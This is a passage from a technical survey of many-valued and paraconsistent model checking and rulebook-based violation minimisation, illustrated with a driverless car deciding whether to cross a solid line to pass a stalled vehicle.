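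Bruns and Godefroid treat each such element e as an expert who counts a fact as true in a state exactly when its value there is e or higher. This gives every expert an ordinary two-valued model. They prove that an expert's model satisfies a formula exactly when the many-valued result is e or higher, so the many-valued result is the join of the elements whose experts' models satisfy the formula. In the four-valued lattice, the experts are the two parties. In the three-valued logic, they are a pessimist, who counts only T as true, and an optimist, who counts T and M as true.

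The witnesses example shows why TT can't be an expert. An expert who counted only unanimous statements as true would reject both "the left lane is blocked" and "the right lane is blocked", and therefore reject "one of them is blocked", although both witnesses accept it. This error doesn't arise with join-irreducible elements if the lattice is distributive, because such an element lies below "a or b" only if it lies below a or below b.

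An analyst therefore can't use just any lattice. Suppose the middle values are "only Ann agrees", "only Bob agrees" and "only Carol agrees", with nothing between these and "everyone agrees". Combining "only Bob agrees" and "only Carol agrees" with "or" then gives "everyone agrees", even though Ann doesn't. This lattice isn't distributive. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), which extends many-valued checking to what groups of agents can bring about, notes that the expert's threshold test can fail for non-distributive lattices.

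If a fact has the value M, so does its negation. The pessimist accepts neither, and the optimist accepts both. An ordinary model can't represent either view, so Bruns and Godefroid give each expert two sets of labels, one for facts and one for negated facts. The second set is redundant when there are two parties whose middle values are each other's negation.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. List the join-irreducible elements.
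2. Pick one that has no other listed element above it, and check the formula on that expert's model.
3. If the formula holds, accept this element and every listed element below it. If the formula fails, reject only this element. Either way, remove the elements just decided from the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, then join the accepted elements.

The acceptances in step 3 need no further checks because an expert lower in the lattice has a lower threshold for counting something as true. In the worst case, the procedure runs one ordinary check per join-irreducible element.

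Suppose the city permits a car to cross the solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, and the county does not. The three-state model gains one fact, *permitted*, whose value is TT in s0 and s2 and TF in s1, with the city's answer first. To find out whether the car can arrive legally, the analyst checks E[*permitted* U *arrived*], which means that on some path the car is permitted at every step until it arrives. The city's expert counts s1 as permitted, so the run s0 s1 s2 … satisfies the formula. The county's expert does not, and s2 can be reached only through s1, so the formula fails. Only TF is accepted, so the result is TF.

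| Property | City | County | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can stay within the rules forever: EG *permitted* | yes | yes | TT |
| The car can arrive without breaking a rule: E[*permitted* U *arrived*] | yes | no | TF |
| The car never breaks a rule, whatever it does: AG *permitted* | yes | no | TF |
| The car arrives, whatever it does: AF *arrived* | no | no | FF |

The dispute does not affect the results in the top and bottom rows. Both authorities agree that the car can obey the rules forever by waiting, and that nothing in the model forces it to arrive.

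The parties here disagree about a fact but agree on the moves. Bruns and Godefroid's reduction requires that agreement because it gives lattice values only to facts. *Multi-Valued Symbolic Model-Checking*, a fuller account of XChek, allows them for moves as well. The restriction doesn't matter for a traffic rule, because a prohibition doesn't stop a car from crossing the line. If the analyst recorded the county's prohibition by deleting the move from s0 to s1 in the county's version, the check would prove for the county that the car never crosses, even though it still could.

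*Efficient Multiple-Valued Model-Checking Using Lattice Representations*, by Chechik, Devereux and colleagues, takes the same approach, turning many-valued checking over distributive lattices into operations on ordinary sets of states. *Multi-Valued Model Checking via Classical Model Checking* generalises and corrects the earlier reductions, so it is the better starting point for an implementation.

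For two parties, the reduction shows that the extra truth values do little by themselves, because the four-valued check gives the same result as two ordinary checks. Most of the benefit and most of the risk come from merging the parties' descriptions. The experts check the merged model, so the city's expert uses a version in which the county's description may have filled the gaps in the city's. That is how the calling feature could lose properties that it had on its own. The reduction is therefore consistent with Easterbrook and Chechik's argument that an analyst can't rely on checking each party's description separately.

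### What to build when the parties disagree

An engineer who has to ship a controller soon may find TF frustrating. It means that the car can arrive legally in the city's view but not in the county's. The engineer probably knew that already, and it doesn't settle whether the car should pull out.

Easterbrook and Chechik would reply that the framework helps people explore disagreements while they are still negotiating, and that it narrows the negotiation. In the telephone example, the parties learn that they must settle what "connected" means but don't need to renegotiate the rule about being able to hang up. This is a fair defence in the requirements phase, but the framework doesn't help a car that reaches the stalled vehicle before the authorities have agreed.

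Even a TT result can mislead, because the two parties may accept different routes. Suppose the car could also get past by driving along the pavement, which the county permits in an emergency and the city doesn't. The model then has a second route to s2, through a state where *permitted* is FT. "The car can arrive without breaking a rule" is now TT, since the city accepts the route over the line and the county accepts the route along the pavement, but there is still no route that both accept. The result is correct, but an engineer would be wrong to read it as permission to build something. It is safer to check whether a particular controller obeys the rules. A controller that crosses the line gets TF and one that uses the pavement gets FT, which shows that neither plan is acceptable to both parties.

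Looking for common ground among the parties' statements has a similar limit. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) defines a middle ground as a consistent set of statements that, where possible, is equivalent to everything the stakeholders said, and otherwise doesn't directly oppose any of their statements. The paper acknowledges that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision. The advantage of a middle ground over a compromise reached by voting is that it keeps some agreement with every stakeholder.

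Huth and Pradhan bring the parties' relative authority into the analysis. Each party's model separates what its owner insists on from what the owner would merely accept, and the analyst ranks the parties, possibly leaving some unranked against each other. Whatever a higher party asserts becomes an obligation on every party below it. For a property φ, the method collects the parties that are obliged to assert it:

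O(φ) = { v : some party ranked equal to or above v asserts φ }.

A party that belongs to both O(φ) and O(¬φ) faces an inconsistency. For example, suppose the car's manufacturer ranks below the city and the county, neither of which ranks above the other, and φ is "a car may cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle". The city asserts φ, so O(φ) contains the city and the manufacturer. The county asserts ¬φ, so O(¬φ) contains the county and the manufacturer. Only the manufacturer is in both sets, so the analyst learns that it faces an inconsistency caused by the city and the county, without building the contradictory model that the manufacturer's obligations would require.

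To compute O(φ), the algorithm starts with the highest-ranked parties. If φ holds in a party's model, the algorithm adds that party and everyone ranked below it to O(φ) without checking them further. If not, it moves on to the remaining parties. Each check can use an existing single-party model checker, with some adaptation.

The ranking doesn't settle the dispute. If the analyst places the county above the city, O(¬φ) grows to include all three parties, and both the city and the manufacturer face an inconsistency. The city's rule is still in force, and the method has shown only that it conflicts with the county's. Somebody has to change a rule or the ranking, or adopt a further principle that the county's rule overrides the city's.

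Huth and Pradhan also use this arrangement to argue that De Morgan lattices don't suit parties of unequal rank. With the manufacturer below the two authorities, the possible sets of obliged parties are the empty set, the manufacturer alone, the manufacturer with the city, the manufacturer with the county, and all three. Ordered by inclusion, these form a lattice with one element just above the bottom and two just below the top. A De Morgan negation requires a lattice that has the same shape upside down, and this one doesn't. They use a pair of lattices instead, one for what the parties assert and one for what they consider possible. Negation maps each lattice to the other, because asserting "not φ" means denying that φ is possible. XChek's quasi-boolean logics work well for parties of equal standing, which stakeholders in a safety-critical project seldom have.

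### When the merge decides the answer

The lawyer's description covers s0 and s1 but not the destination s2, so she has no opinion about the move from s1 to s2. One policy for merging her description with the passenger's is to accept the answer of whichever party has one. The passenger's "yes" then makes the move TT, and "the car can arrive" may come out true for both. Easterbrook and Chechik also offer a policy for competing versions of the same system, under which any move missing from a party's description counts as false for that party. The move from s1 to s2 is then false for the lawyer, and "the car can arrive" is true only for the passenger, although neither description has changed.

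Chechik and colleagues give the example of a thermostat with two descriptions, one of a heater and one of an air conditioner. The property is that the system can move to a certain idle state from every state in one step, which is false for the heater and true for the air conditioner. When they merged the descriptions with the three-valued logic, the result was false, although one might expect a disagreement to give "maybe". The merged model includes the state in which the heater runs, and that state has no move to the idle state. The merge treats the move into the heater's running state as simply true, even though the air-conditioner description doesn't contain that state.

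A coarser logic can also give an answer that misrepresents the parties' views. Suppose three road engineers vote on x and y. Ann accepts both, Bob accepts only x, and Carol accepts only y, so each statement has a majority. In Easterbrook and Chechik's majority logic, the values run in a line from unanimous rejection through "majority false" and "majority true" to unanimous acceptance, so "x and y" is also "majority true", even though only Ann accepts both. The three-valued logic would return "maybe", which is vague but correct.

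The logics of the original descriptions also limit what a merge can produce. In the scheme from *Merging and Evolution of Data Bases* (2026), merging two classical descriptions can produce contradictions but no gaps, merging two that already have gaps can produce both, and some combinations can't be merged.

Easterbrook and Chechik acknowledge that choosing a merge "is not easy", and they offer a library of logics and templates for common situations, such as competing versions or added features. For the three-valued logic, they also guarantee that a result of T or F on the merged model holds for each party's model, provided the merge assigns T only where every party says true, F only where every party says false, and M everywhere else. The thermostat merge can't have met this condition, since it gave false for a property that was true in the air-conditioner model. To meet it, a merge must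 assign M to gaps as well as to open disagreements, which leads to more results of "maybe".

An analyst can also run the check under several merges and see whether the result changes. If "the car can arrive" is true for both parties under one merge but not another, the result depends on how the merge treats the lawyer's silence, and the sensible next step is to ask her. Each merge reduces to a few ordinary checks, so the comparison takes little compute for models of this size.

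*How to Agree to Disagree* (2022) avoids merging the sources. It presents standpoint logic, in which statements carry labels such as "according to the land-use agency", so each conclusion stays attached to its source. In its example, one source identifies forests by their ecosystem and the other by how people use the land. Combining the two and weakening the result just enough to make it consistent would classify an ecosystem and a plot of land as forests without recording whose definition applied to which.

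The same problem arises if the city counts two wheels over the line as crossing and the county counts only a whole car. If an analyst merges both meanings under the name *cross*, the authorities will appear to disagree about whether a car crossed, when they actually disagree about what the word means. The analyst can avoid this in XBel by giving the two meanings separate names in the signature map, but only after learning that they differ. In the telephone example, the difference was discovered only when a property held in one version and failed in the other.

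## Containing contradictions: paraconsistent temporal logics

Easterbrook and Chechik's XBel framework keeps two people's views separate when they disagree. It helps less when a single source contradicts itself. Suppose one article of a city's traffic code permits a car to cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, and another forbids crossing for any reason. If an analyst assumes both, the checker can prove any claim, including that the car never speeds, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion).

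Paraconsistent logics leave a contradiction in place and limit what follows from it. An engineer can use one without believing that a car can both cross a line and not cross it. A city may take years to amend a contradictory traffic code, and an engineer who has to work with it in the meantime should still be able to check a car's speed.

### Belnap's four values

Belnap-Dunn logic, the work of Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn, records the evidence for a statement separately from the evidence against it. Cruz, Madeira and Barbosa (2022), in *A Logic for Paraconsistent Transition Systems*, write each value as a pair, with the evidence for the statement first:

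- true is (T, F)
- false is (F, T)
- both is (T, T)
- neither is (F, F)

There are two ways to order these values. With F below T, they are

- the truth order: (a, b) ≤ (c, d) if a ≤ c and b ≥ d
- the information order: (a, b) ≤ (c, d) if a ≤ c and b ≤ d.

In the truth order, adding evidence for the statement or removing evidence against it moves its value up, so "true" is at the top and "false" at the bottom. "Both" and "neither" lie between them and are unranked relative to each other. In the information order, adding evidence of either kind moves the value up, so "neither" is at the bottom and "both" at the top.

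In the truth order, "and" is the greatest lower bound and "or" is the least upper bound. "Not" swaps the two halves of the pair, so "both" is its own negation.

In s1, the state in which the car is over the line, *permitted* has the value "both" because the code supplies evidence for and against it. Suppose the car also breaks the speed limit while it passes the stalled vehicle, so that *slow* (within the limit) is false in s1. In classical logic, "permitted and not permitted" implies *slow*. In Belnap's logic, the premise has the value "both" and the conclusion is false, so the inference fails and the analyst can still find the speeding.

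The four values can also give surprising results. If one statement has the value "both" and another has the value "neither", their conjunction is false, because a conjunction has evidence for it only if each part does, and evidence against either part counts against the whole. For example, the hazard "an oncoming car is near and the road is icy" comes out false if reports about the car contradict each other and nobody has reported on the ice. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that the hazard has been ruled out.

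### Running the check on an ordinary model checker

In *Logics and Translations for Inconsistency-tolerant Model Checking*, Kamide and Endo add a second negation, written ∼, to the standard temporal logics LTL (linear temporal logic) and CTL, and call the extended versions pLTL and pCTL. LTL formulas describe single runs and can express rules such as "never cross". In the models for pLTL and pCTL, a state can carry a label for p, a label for ∼p, both or neither. The ordinary negation ¬ stays in the language, and ¬p holds in a state exactly when the label for p is missing.

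An ordinary model checker doesn't understand ∼, so Kamide and Endo translate it away. Each negated atom ∼p becomes a fresh atom p′. To the checker, p and p′ are two unrelated facts, like *blocked* and *arrived*, and nothing special happens when a state has both. If ∼ stands in front of a longer formula, the translation pushes it inwards until it reaches the atoms:

- ∼∼φ becomes φ
- ∼(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ∼φ ∨ ∼ψ, and ∼(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ∼φ ∧ ∼ψ
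- ∼Xφ becomes X∼φ
- ∼Gφ becomes F∼φ, and ∼Fφ becomes G∼φ
- ∼AGφ becomes EF∼φ, ∼EFφ becomes AG∼φ, and ∼AFφ becomes EG∼φ.

Consider the rule that the car is over the line only where the code permits it, AG(∼*cross* ∨ *permitted*). Its negation translates as follows.

1. Start with ∼AG(∼*cross* ∨ *permitted*).
2. Push ∼ through AG to get EF ∼(∼*cross* ∨ *permitted*).
3. Push it through "or" to get EF(∼∼*cross* ∧ ∼*permitted*).
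4. Cancel the double negation to get EF(*cross* ∧ ∼*permitted*).
5. Replace the negated atom to get EF(*cross* ∧ *permitted*′).

The last formula is ordinary CTL. It means that the car can reach a state where it is over the line and the code forbids it from being there.

Kamide and Endo prove that a formula is valid in pCTL exactly when its translation is valid in CTL. The lemma behind this theorem is more useful for model checking because it applies to any particular model. If an analyst renames every label ∼p in the model to p′, a formula holds in a state of the original model exactly when its translation holds in the same state of the renamed one. To check pCTL formulas with an existing CTL checker, an analyst therefore needs only a program that rewrites the checker's input.

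The analyst runs the checker twice, once on the translation of φ and once on the translation of ∼φ, to get one of Belnap's four values. The table gives the results for the stalled-car model with the contradictory code. The model has no labels about oncoming traffic.

| Claim | Check for φ | Check for ∼φ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is over the line only where permitted | AG(*cross*′ ∨ *permitted*): yes | EF(*cross* ∧ *permitted*′): yes | both |
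| The car stays within the speed limit | AG *slow*: no | EF *slow*′: yes | false |
| The car can arrive | EF *arrived*: yes | AG *arrived*′: no | true |
| The car can meet oncoming traffic | EF *oncoming*: no | AG *oncoming*′: no | neither |

The contradiction changes only the answer about crossing. The last row shows a further benefit. An ordinary model treats a missing fact as false, which is why the rule about giving way passed vacuously.

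Kamide and Endo's example is a diagram of a patient's health. When a check-up finds a tumour that may or may not be malignant, they label the patient's state both *healthy* and ∼*healthy*. This seems the wrong value because the doctors don't yet know whether the patient has cancer, which calls for "neither". A checker that looks for the label *healthy* will also find it on someone who may be seriously ill.

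Conditional rules can also come out as "both" even when no source has contradicted itself. In pLTL, "if φ then ψ" is verified when φ lacks support or ψ has it, and refuted when nothing counts against φ and something counts against ψ. Suppose nobody has recorded whether the lane is blocked, and the code forbids crossing. Then "if the lane is blocked, the car may cross" is verified because there is no evidence that the lane is blocked, and refuted because there is no evidence that it isn't and the code forbids crossing. Kamide and Endo mention an alternative, due to Sergei Odintsov, in which a conditional is refuted only if φ has support and something counts against ψ. Under that definition, the example rule is verified and not refuted. Kamide and Endo's translation works for either version with small changes, so an engineer can use either, but Odintsov's looks safer for anyone who wants "both"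 to mean that a source contradicted itself.

### Moves with evidence for and against

In pCTL, facts can be contradictory, but each move either exists or doesn't. In the paraconsistent transition systems of Cruz and colleagues, every move carries two weights, typically numbers between 0 and 1. One measures the evidence that the move can happen, and the other measures the evidence that something prevents it. The evidence is inconsistent if the weights add up to more than 1, and vague if they add up to less than 1.

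Suppose the test records for the driverless car give pulling out a weight of 0.7 for and 0.6 against, and give passing the stalled car 0.9 for and 0.1 against. A follow-up paper, *Paraconsistent Transition Systems* (Cruz, Madeira and Barbosa, 2023), defines the weight for a whole run as the lowest weight for any of its moves, and the weight against it as the highest weight against any of them. The route to the destination therefore gets 0.7 for and 0.6 against. These add up to 1.3, so the evidence about the route is inconsistent. The inconsistency must come from pulling out, because the two weights given to passing the stalled car add up to exactly 1.

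The logic for these systems includes an operator, ∘, that checks for contradictions. The formula ∘φ is true if the evidence about φ is consistent and false if it is contradictory. Engineers can therefore write a requirement that applies only where the evidence is consistent.

The obvious difficulty is choosing the weights. The group's main application is quantum circuits, where a quantum bit holds its state for a limited time that manufacturers quote as a range. The shortest time gives the weight against a step, and the longest gives the weight for it. A traffic code has no such range, and it is hard to see what would justify giving a prohibition a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.8.

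Cunha, Madeira and Barbosa (2025), in *Paraconsistent Relations as a Variant of Kleene Algebras*, extend the idea from moves to programs. A Kleene algebra with tests is a set of equations for programs that combine simpler ones by choice (+), sequence (·) and repetition (*). With ᾱ for the negation of a test α, "if α then p else q" is α·p + ᾱ·q. Two of the equations for tests are

- α·ᾱ = 0, so no test both passes and fails
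- α + ᾱ = 1, so every test passes or fails.

Cunha and colleagues drop these two and prove that sets and relations weighted with pairs of evidence satisfy all the others. In this algebra, a controller can contain the line "if crossing is permitted, pull out, otherwise wait" even when *permitted* has the value "both". Each branch then also gets the value "both", so although the algebra can represent the program, we can't use it to predict what the car will do.

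### Measuring how inconsistent a specification is

If the code contains several contradictions, the city will want to know which to fix first. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (Corea, Grant and Thimm, 2022) proposes a way to score them. It deals with rules for business processes, written in LTL over runs of a fixed finite length, with states t0 to tm.

At each state a fact has the value 0, 1 or B (for "both"), in the order 0 < B < 1, and there is no value for "neither". "And" takes the lower value, "or" takes the higher, and the negation of B is B. An assignment of values satisfies a formula if the formula has the value 1 or B at t0. X refers to the next state, and G and F also start there, so G φ means that φ holds at every state after the current one.

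Two contradictory requirements can now both be satisfied by assigning some B's. Corea and colleagues measure how few B's are needed in two ways. Their time measure is the smallest number of states that must contain a B, and their contension measure is the smallest number of B's overall. As an example, suppose a run has four states, t0 to t3, and *horn* means that the driver may sound the horn.

| Requirements | States with a B | Number of B's |
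|---|---|---|
| X *permitted*, X ¬*permitted* | 1 | 1 |
| X *permitted*, X ¬*permitted*, X *horn*, X ¬*horn* | 1 | 2 |
| G *permitted*, G ¬*permitted* | 3 | 3 |
| G *permitted*, G ¬*permitted*, G *horn*, G ¬*horn* | 3 | 6 |

In the third row, G *permitted* rules out the value 0 at t1, t2 and t3, and G ¬*permitted* rules out the value 1, so only B is left at each of these states. Corea and colleagues show that six older measures, designed for logic without time, give the first and third rows the same score. For instance, one counts the smallest contradictory subsets, and each row has exactly one.

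The scores measure the extent of a contradiction but not the harm it could cause. A contradiction about whether the car may pull out at the next step scores 1, even if a lorry is coming, while a permanent contradiction about the horn scores 3 here and more on a longer run. The city could therefore use the measure to sort contradictions by how long they last, but would need something else to sort them by danger.

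One published example also shows how easily a contradiction can be lost when requirements are formalized. It requires that a happens at the start, that b follows every a, and that b never follows an a. Corea and colleagues give it a contension score of 1. But under their definition of G, the two rules about b apply only from t1 onwards. A run in which a happens only at t0 therefore satisfies all three requirements, so the score should be 0.

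### A language model as the contradictory source

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) applies Belnap's idea to language models, which often contradict themselves. It extends a 2025 system in which a logical reasoning program gets its facts from a language model.

When the program needs the truth value of a simple claim, such as "America was discovered in 1492", it sends the model two separate prompts. One asks whether the model can verify the claim, and the other whether it can refute it. The two answers form one of Belnap's pairs. In this example the model could do neither, since the date depends on who counts as the discoverer. The program takes a majority vote over repeated samples and then stores the result permanently, because a proof makes no sense if its premises can change halfway through. (There is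 also a mark for an unusable answer, which allows nine pairs in theory. Only Belnap's four occurred in the tests.)

The reasoning uses a paraconsistent logic called analytic containment. Allen and colleagues prove that its proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the facts. They make clear that this is a modest result, because the rules of the logic never depended on where the facts came from. The theorem covers the steps of an argument but not its premises, so if the model is wrong about a drug, the program will still reason correctly from a false premise.

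To find out how good the premises are, they tested six models of the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 generation on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). As a baseline, the same models gave a single true-or-false verdict. The results for the three larger models follow. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that gives equal weight to true and false claims.

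| Benchmark | Macro F1, two prompts | Claims with a definite verdict | Macro F1, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| SimpleQA | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |

The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because the two scores cover different claims. The two-prompt score excludes the roughly 41% of claims on which the model answered "both" or "neither", which are probably the harder ones, while the single-prompt baseline had to answer every claim. A fairer comparison would let the baseline skip its least confident 41% too. The two-prompt method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

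It isn't clear what a "both" from a language model means either. The larger models gave this answer for about 30% of the claims. On SimpleQA, with prompts that asked for reasoning but gave no examples, the GPT models answered "both" for 59.0% of claims and the Claude models for 19.6%. Since the claims were the same, much of the difference must come from how each model responds when asked to verify or refute a claim, rather than from conflicting evidence in the world.

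The most persuasive result is a demonstration on 228 statements about medicines, from which the program inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, some involving inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. In a classical reasoner, any one contradiction would have made every statement about medicines provable. With this program, the rest of the statements remained usable, and a pharmacist could use the contradictions to find entries to correct.

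### Acting on a contradiction

A car for which *permitted* has the value "both" must still either wait or pull out. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) deals with a similar problem in the analysis of strategic conflicts, such as those between two nations. These conflicts are between decision-makers rather than requirements, but the step from four values to a decision is the same.

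Kato gives each option open to a decision-maker one of Belnap's four values. A situation is feasible to the degree that all its options are, so their values are joined with "and". A reduction operator then turns the result into yes or no. "True" must become yes and "false" must become no, but "both" and "neither" can each become either, so there are exactly four operators.

| Operator | "Both" becomes | "Neither" becomes |
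|---|---|---|
| Conservative | no | no |
| Precautionary | yes | no |
| Contradiction-averse | no | yes |
| Optimistic | yes | yes |

The stalled car has to keep waiting under the conservative and contradiction-averse operators but may cross under the other two. Kato suggests running an analysis under all four. If the outcome is the same each time, nobody has to settle how to treat doubtful evidence. Here the outcomes differ, so whoever chooses the operator decides whether the car may cross.

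Because the conjunction of "both" and "neither" is false, a situation that depends on one contradictory option and one unknown option is infeasible under every operator, even the optimistic one. This result is cautious when the question is whether something can be done, but incautious when the statement is about a hazard, as with the icy road.

Kato wrote parts of the theory in Lean, the proof language that Mei and Douglas used, and this exposed a mistake. An earlier version required that an operator which accepts a value also accept every value above it in the information order. The conservative operator violates this requirement because it accepts "true" but rejects "both", which is above "true" in that order. The requirement was a bad one, since new evidence against a plan should be able to stop it. Kato now uses the truth order, and all four operators satisfy the revised requirement.

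The theory also includes a safety guarantee. The analyst removes every catastrophic situation and every situation from which a single move leads to a catastrophe. If all the decision-makers stay within the remaining situations, they never reach a catastrophe. Kato calls this guarantee conditional because the theorem does not ensure that they stay there. On the road, the guarantee would depend on the oncoming drivers as well as the car.

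None of these works reports checking a deployed AI system. Corea and colleagues leave model checking with their three truth values to future work, and the system of Allen and colleagues, which comes closest to current AI, is a proof of concept. A lack of software probably isn't the main obstacle, since Kamide and Endo's translation works with existing model checkers. The more likely reason seems to be that companies just fix the contradictions they find in their own specifications. If so, these logics are best suited to specifications that engineers can't edit, such as traffic law, and sources too large to clear of contradictions, such as a language model.

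### Losing the argument by elimination

Critics of paraconsistent logic commonly object that it also blocks good arguments. Belnap's logic avoids explosion by giving up disjunctive syllogism, the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q. Safety engineers often use this step, as when they rule out one of two possible causes of a failure and conclude that the other was responsible.

Suppose the safety case for the driverless car, the document arguing that it is safe, relies on the requirement "no oncoming car is near, or the driverless car gives way", which an engineer writes as AG(∼*oncoming* ∨ *yield*). One day the perception software records an oncoming car in one field and a clear road in another, so *oncoming* has the value "both", and the driverless car doesn't give way. The translated requirement is AG(*oncoming*′ ∨ *yield*), and the state carries the label *oncoming*′, so the check passes.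 Anyone who reads that the requirement holds, and knows that an oncoming car was near, will wrongly conclude that the driverless car gave way.

The engineer can avoid this serious failure. Running the second check, for EF(*oncoming* ∧ *yield*′), shows that the requirement is refuted as well as verified. A tool that prints "both" instead of "passed" would alert the engineer. Kamide and Endo's logics also keep the classical connectives, so the engineer can write AG(*oncoming* → *yield*). That check correctly fails in this state, because there is evidence of an oncoming car and the driverless car doesn't give way. Alternatively, the engineer could use the ∘ operator of Cruz and colleagues to add the premise that the evidence about oncoming traffic is consistent, which makes the elimination valid again.

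Classical logic wouldn't have saved the safety case either, because explosion makes any conclusion drawn from a contradictory log worthless.

These repairs require someone to choose a negation for every "not" in the specification, and the English wording doesn't show which one is meant. If the engineer uses ¬ for everything, explosion returns, and the traffic code again entails that the car never speeds. A sensible policy is to use ∼ for what sources report and the classical connectives for what the car must do. The engineer must then decide which kind each statement is, and "no car may cross" in a traffic code is arguably both.

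### When "both" satisfies everything

Logics that tolerate contradictions can count too many specifications as satisfiable. If every fact has the value B at every state, then every formula made from "and", "or", negation and the temporal operators also has the value B, and so counts as satisfied. Corea and colleagues prove that any formula in their logic is satisfiable, as long as it doesn't refer to a time beyond the end of the run. Testing whether such a specification can be satisfied is therefore pointless, because the answer is always yes.

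Although this matters less when the checker examines a finished model, which already determines the values, it matters a great deal when software can choose them. A program that repairs specifications, for example, could mark every fact as contradictory and report success, much as the repair tools described earlier could replace every requirement with "true".

The usual remedy is to consider only assignments with as few B's as possible, which is also how Corea and colleagues define their measures. If the code both permits and forbids crossing at the next step and also requires the car to be slow at that step, the assignment with the fewest B's gives *permitted* the value B but makes *slow* true rather than B, so the speed rule again constrains the car as it normally would.

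Minimal inconsistency also restores much of the argument by elimination. Suppose the premises are "the lane is clear or the car waits" and "the lane is not clear". Some assignments satisfy both without any B's, and the car waits in all of them, so it follows that the car waits. If somebody then adds the report "the lane is clear", the value of "the lane is clear" must be B. That already satisfies the first premise, so it no longer follows that the car waits, even though the new report doesn't mention waiting. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. An engineer who relies on minimal inconsistency therefore has to repeat earlier checks whenever the specification grows, including checks on rules that the new text doesn't mention.

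## Ranking requirements and minimising violations

A car has to do something even when every option violates its specification. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) addresses this problem with a method developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, which treats no situation as impossible. If every available outcome is bad, the car should choose the least bad one. Engineers therefore decide in advance which rules take priority, and a check tests whether the car broke the least important rules it could, by as little as it could.

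An exception such as "never cross unless the lane was just blocked" resolves one conflict in one kind of situation. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that writing an exception for every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable. A ranking also covers situations that nobody thought of, which is useful but risky. If a car's ranking puts making progress above not crossing a solid line, the car may cross the line to pass a slow cyclist as well as a stalled car.

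### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues treat a rule as a function r that assigns a number r(x) ≥ 0 to every possible outcome x, where an outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. Zero means the outcome complies, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. For a limit of 45 km/h, r could be 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. But then, once a car has sped up to avoid an accident, slowing down again doesn't reduce r. Censi and colleagues suggest using the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a collision.

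A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. Two rules may share a rank, or have no ranking relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, wherever x does worse on a rule, it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this is the lexicographic order. The most important rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary.

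One of their examples closely matches the Singapore rules about the one-metre gap and the double white line. A car approaches an obstacle and can take four paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: pass over the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
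| d: pass over the line by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting blocked is at the top and the rule about length is at the bottom. The line rule and the gap rule are between them, and neither ranks above the other. Paths b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter, but the rulebook doesn't rank b against c or d. Path b becomes the best if the engineer places the line rule above the gap rule, and c becomes the best if the order is reversed.

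Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already contains. An engineer can rank two rules that had no ranking between them, merge two rules of equal rank into one (with a weighted sum, for example), or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a basic rulebook and let each region add to it. The theorem doesn't cover adding a rule at the top, so an engineer who finds late that a collision rule is missing has to recheck everything.

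### Measuring a violation with signal temporal logic

The temporal logics described so far give yes-or-no answers. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to quantities that change over time, such as speed, and also gives a number called robustness. Robustness is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it.

Let d be the distance in metres from the side of the car to the solid line, negative when the car is over the line. The standard definition of robustness is as follows.

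- The robustness of "d ≥ 0" at a given time is the value of d at that time.
- "Not φ" has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" has the lower of the two values.
- G φ has the lowest value of φ over the time interval.
- F φ has the highest.

If the car goes 1.2 metres over the line at its furthest point, the rule "never cross", or G(d ≥ 0), has a robustness of −1.2. Halder and colleagues count this as a violation of 1.2. They count any positive robustness as a violation of 0, so keeping further from the line than required does not lower the violation.

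This measure records how deep a violation is but not how long it lasts. A car that is 1.2 metres over the line for a second gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute. Halder and colleagues found that the measure couldn't distinguish a car that returns to its lane after overtaking from one that doesn't, so they added a term for duration, with an adjustable weight.

The rule for "and" also causes trouble if an engineer joins all the requirements into one formula. The rule takes the lowest number, and the choice between "1.2 metres over the line" and "4 seconds late" depends on whether the engineer measures distance in metres or centimetres. Rulebooks avoid this problem by keeping a separate number for each rule.

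### A strict order or a weighted sum

Suppose passing the stalled car keeps the driverless car over the line for 4 seconds, and waiting behind it makes the trip fail. Many planners combine such violations into a weighted sum. If each second over the line has weight w and a failed trip has weight v, the sum is 4w for crossing and v for waiting. The car crosses when v is greater than 4w.

With w = 1 and v = 6, the car passes a stalled car but waits behind a stalled lorry that takes 10 seconds to pass. Under a lexicographic order, it treats both vehicles the same way. It always crosses the line if completing the trip ranks above not crossing the line, and otherwise it always waits.

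Under the weighted sum, a longer violation needs a better reason, which is arguably sensible. But an engineer who chose the number 6 with stalled cars in mind has also made a decision about lorries, perhaps without noticing. Halder and colleagues argue that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation, are easy to misinterpret and often need rescaling.

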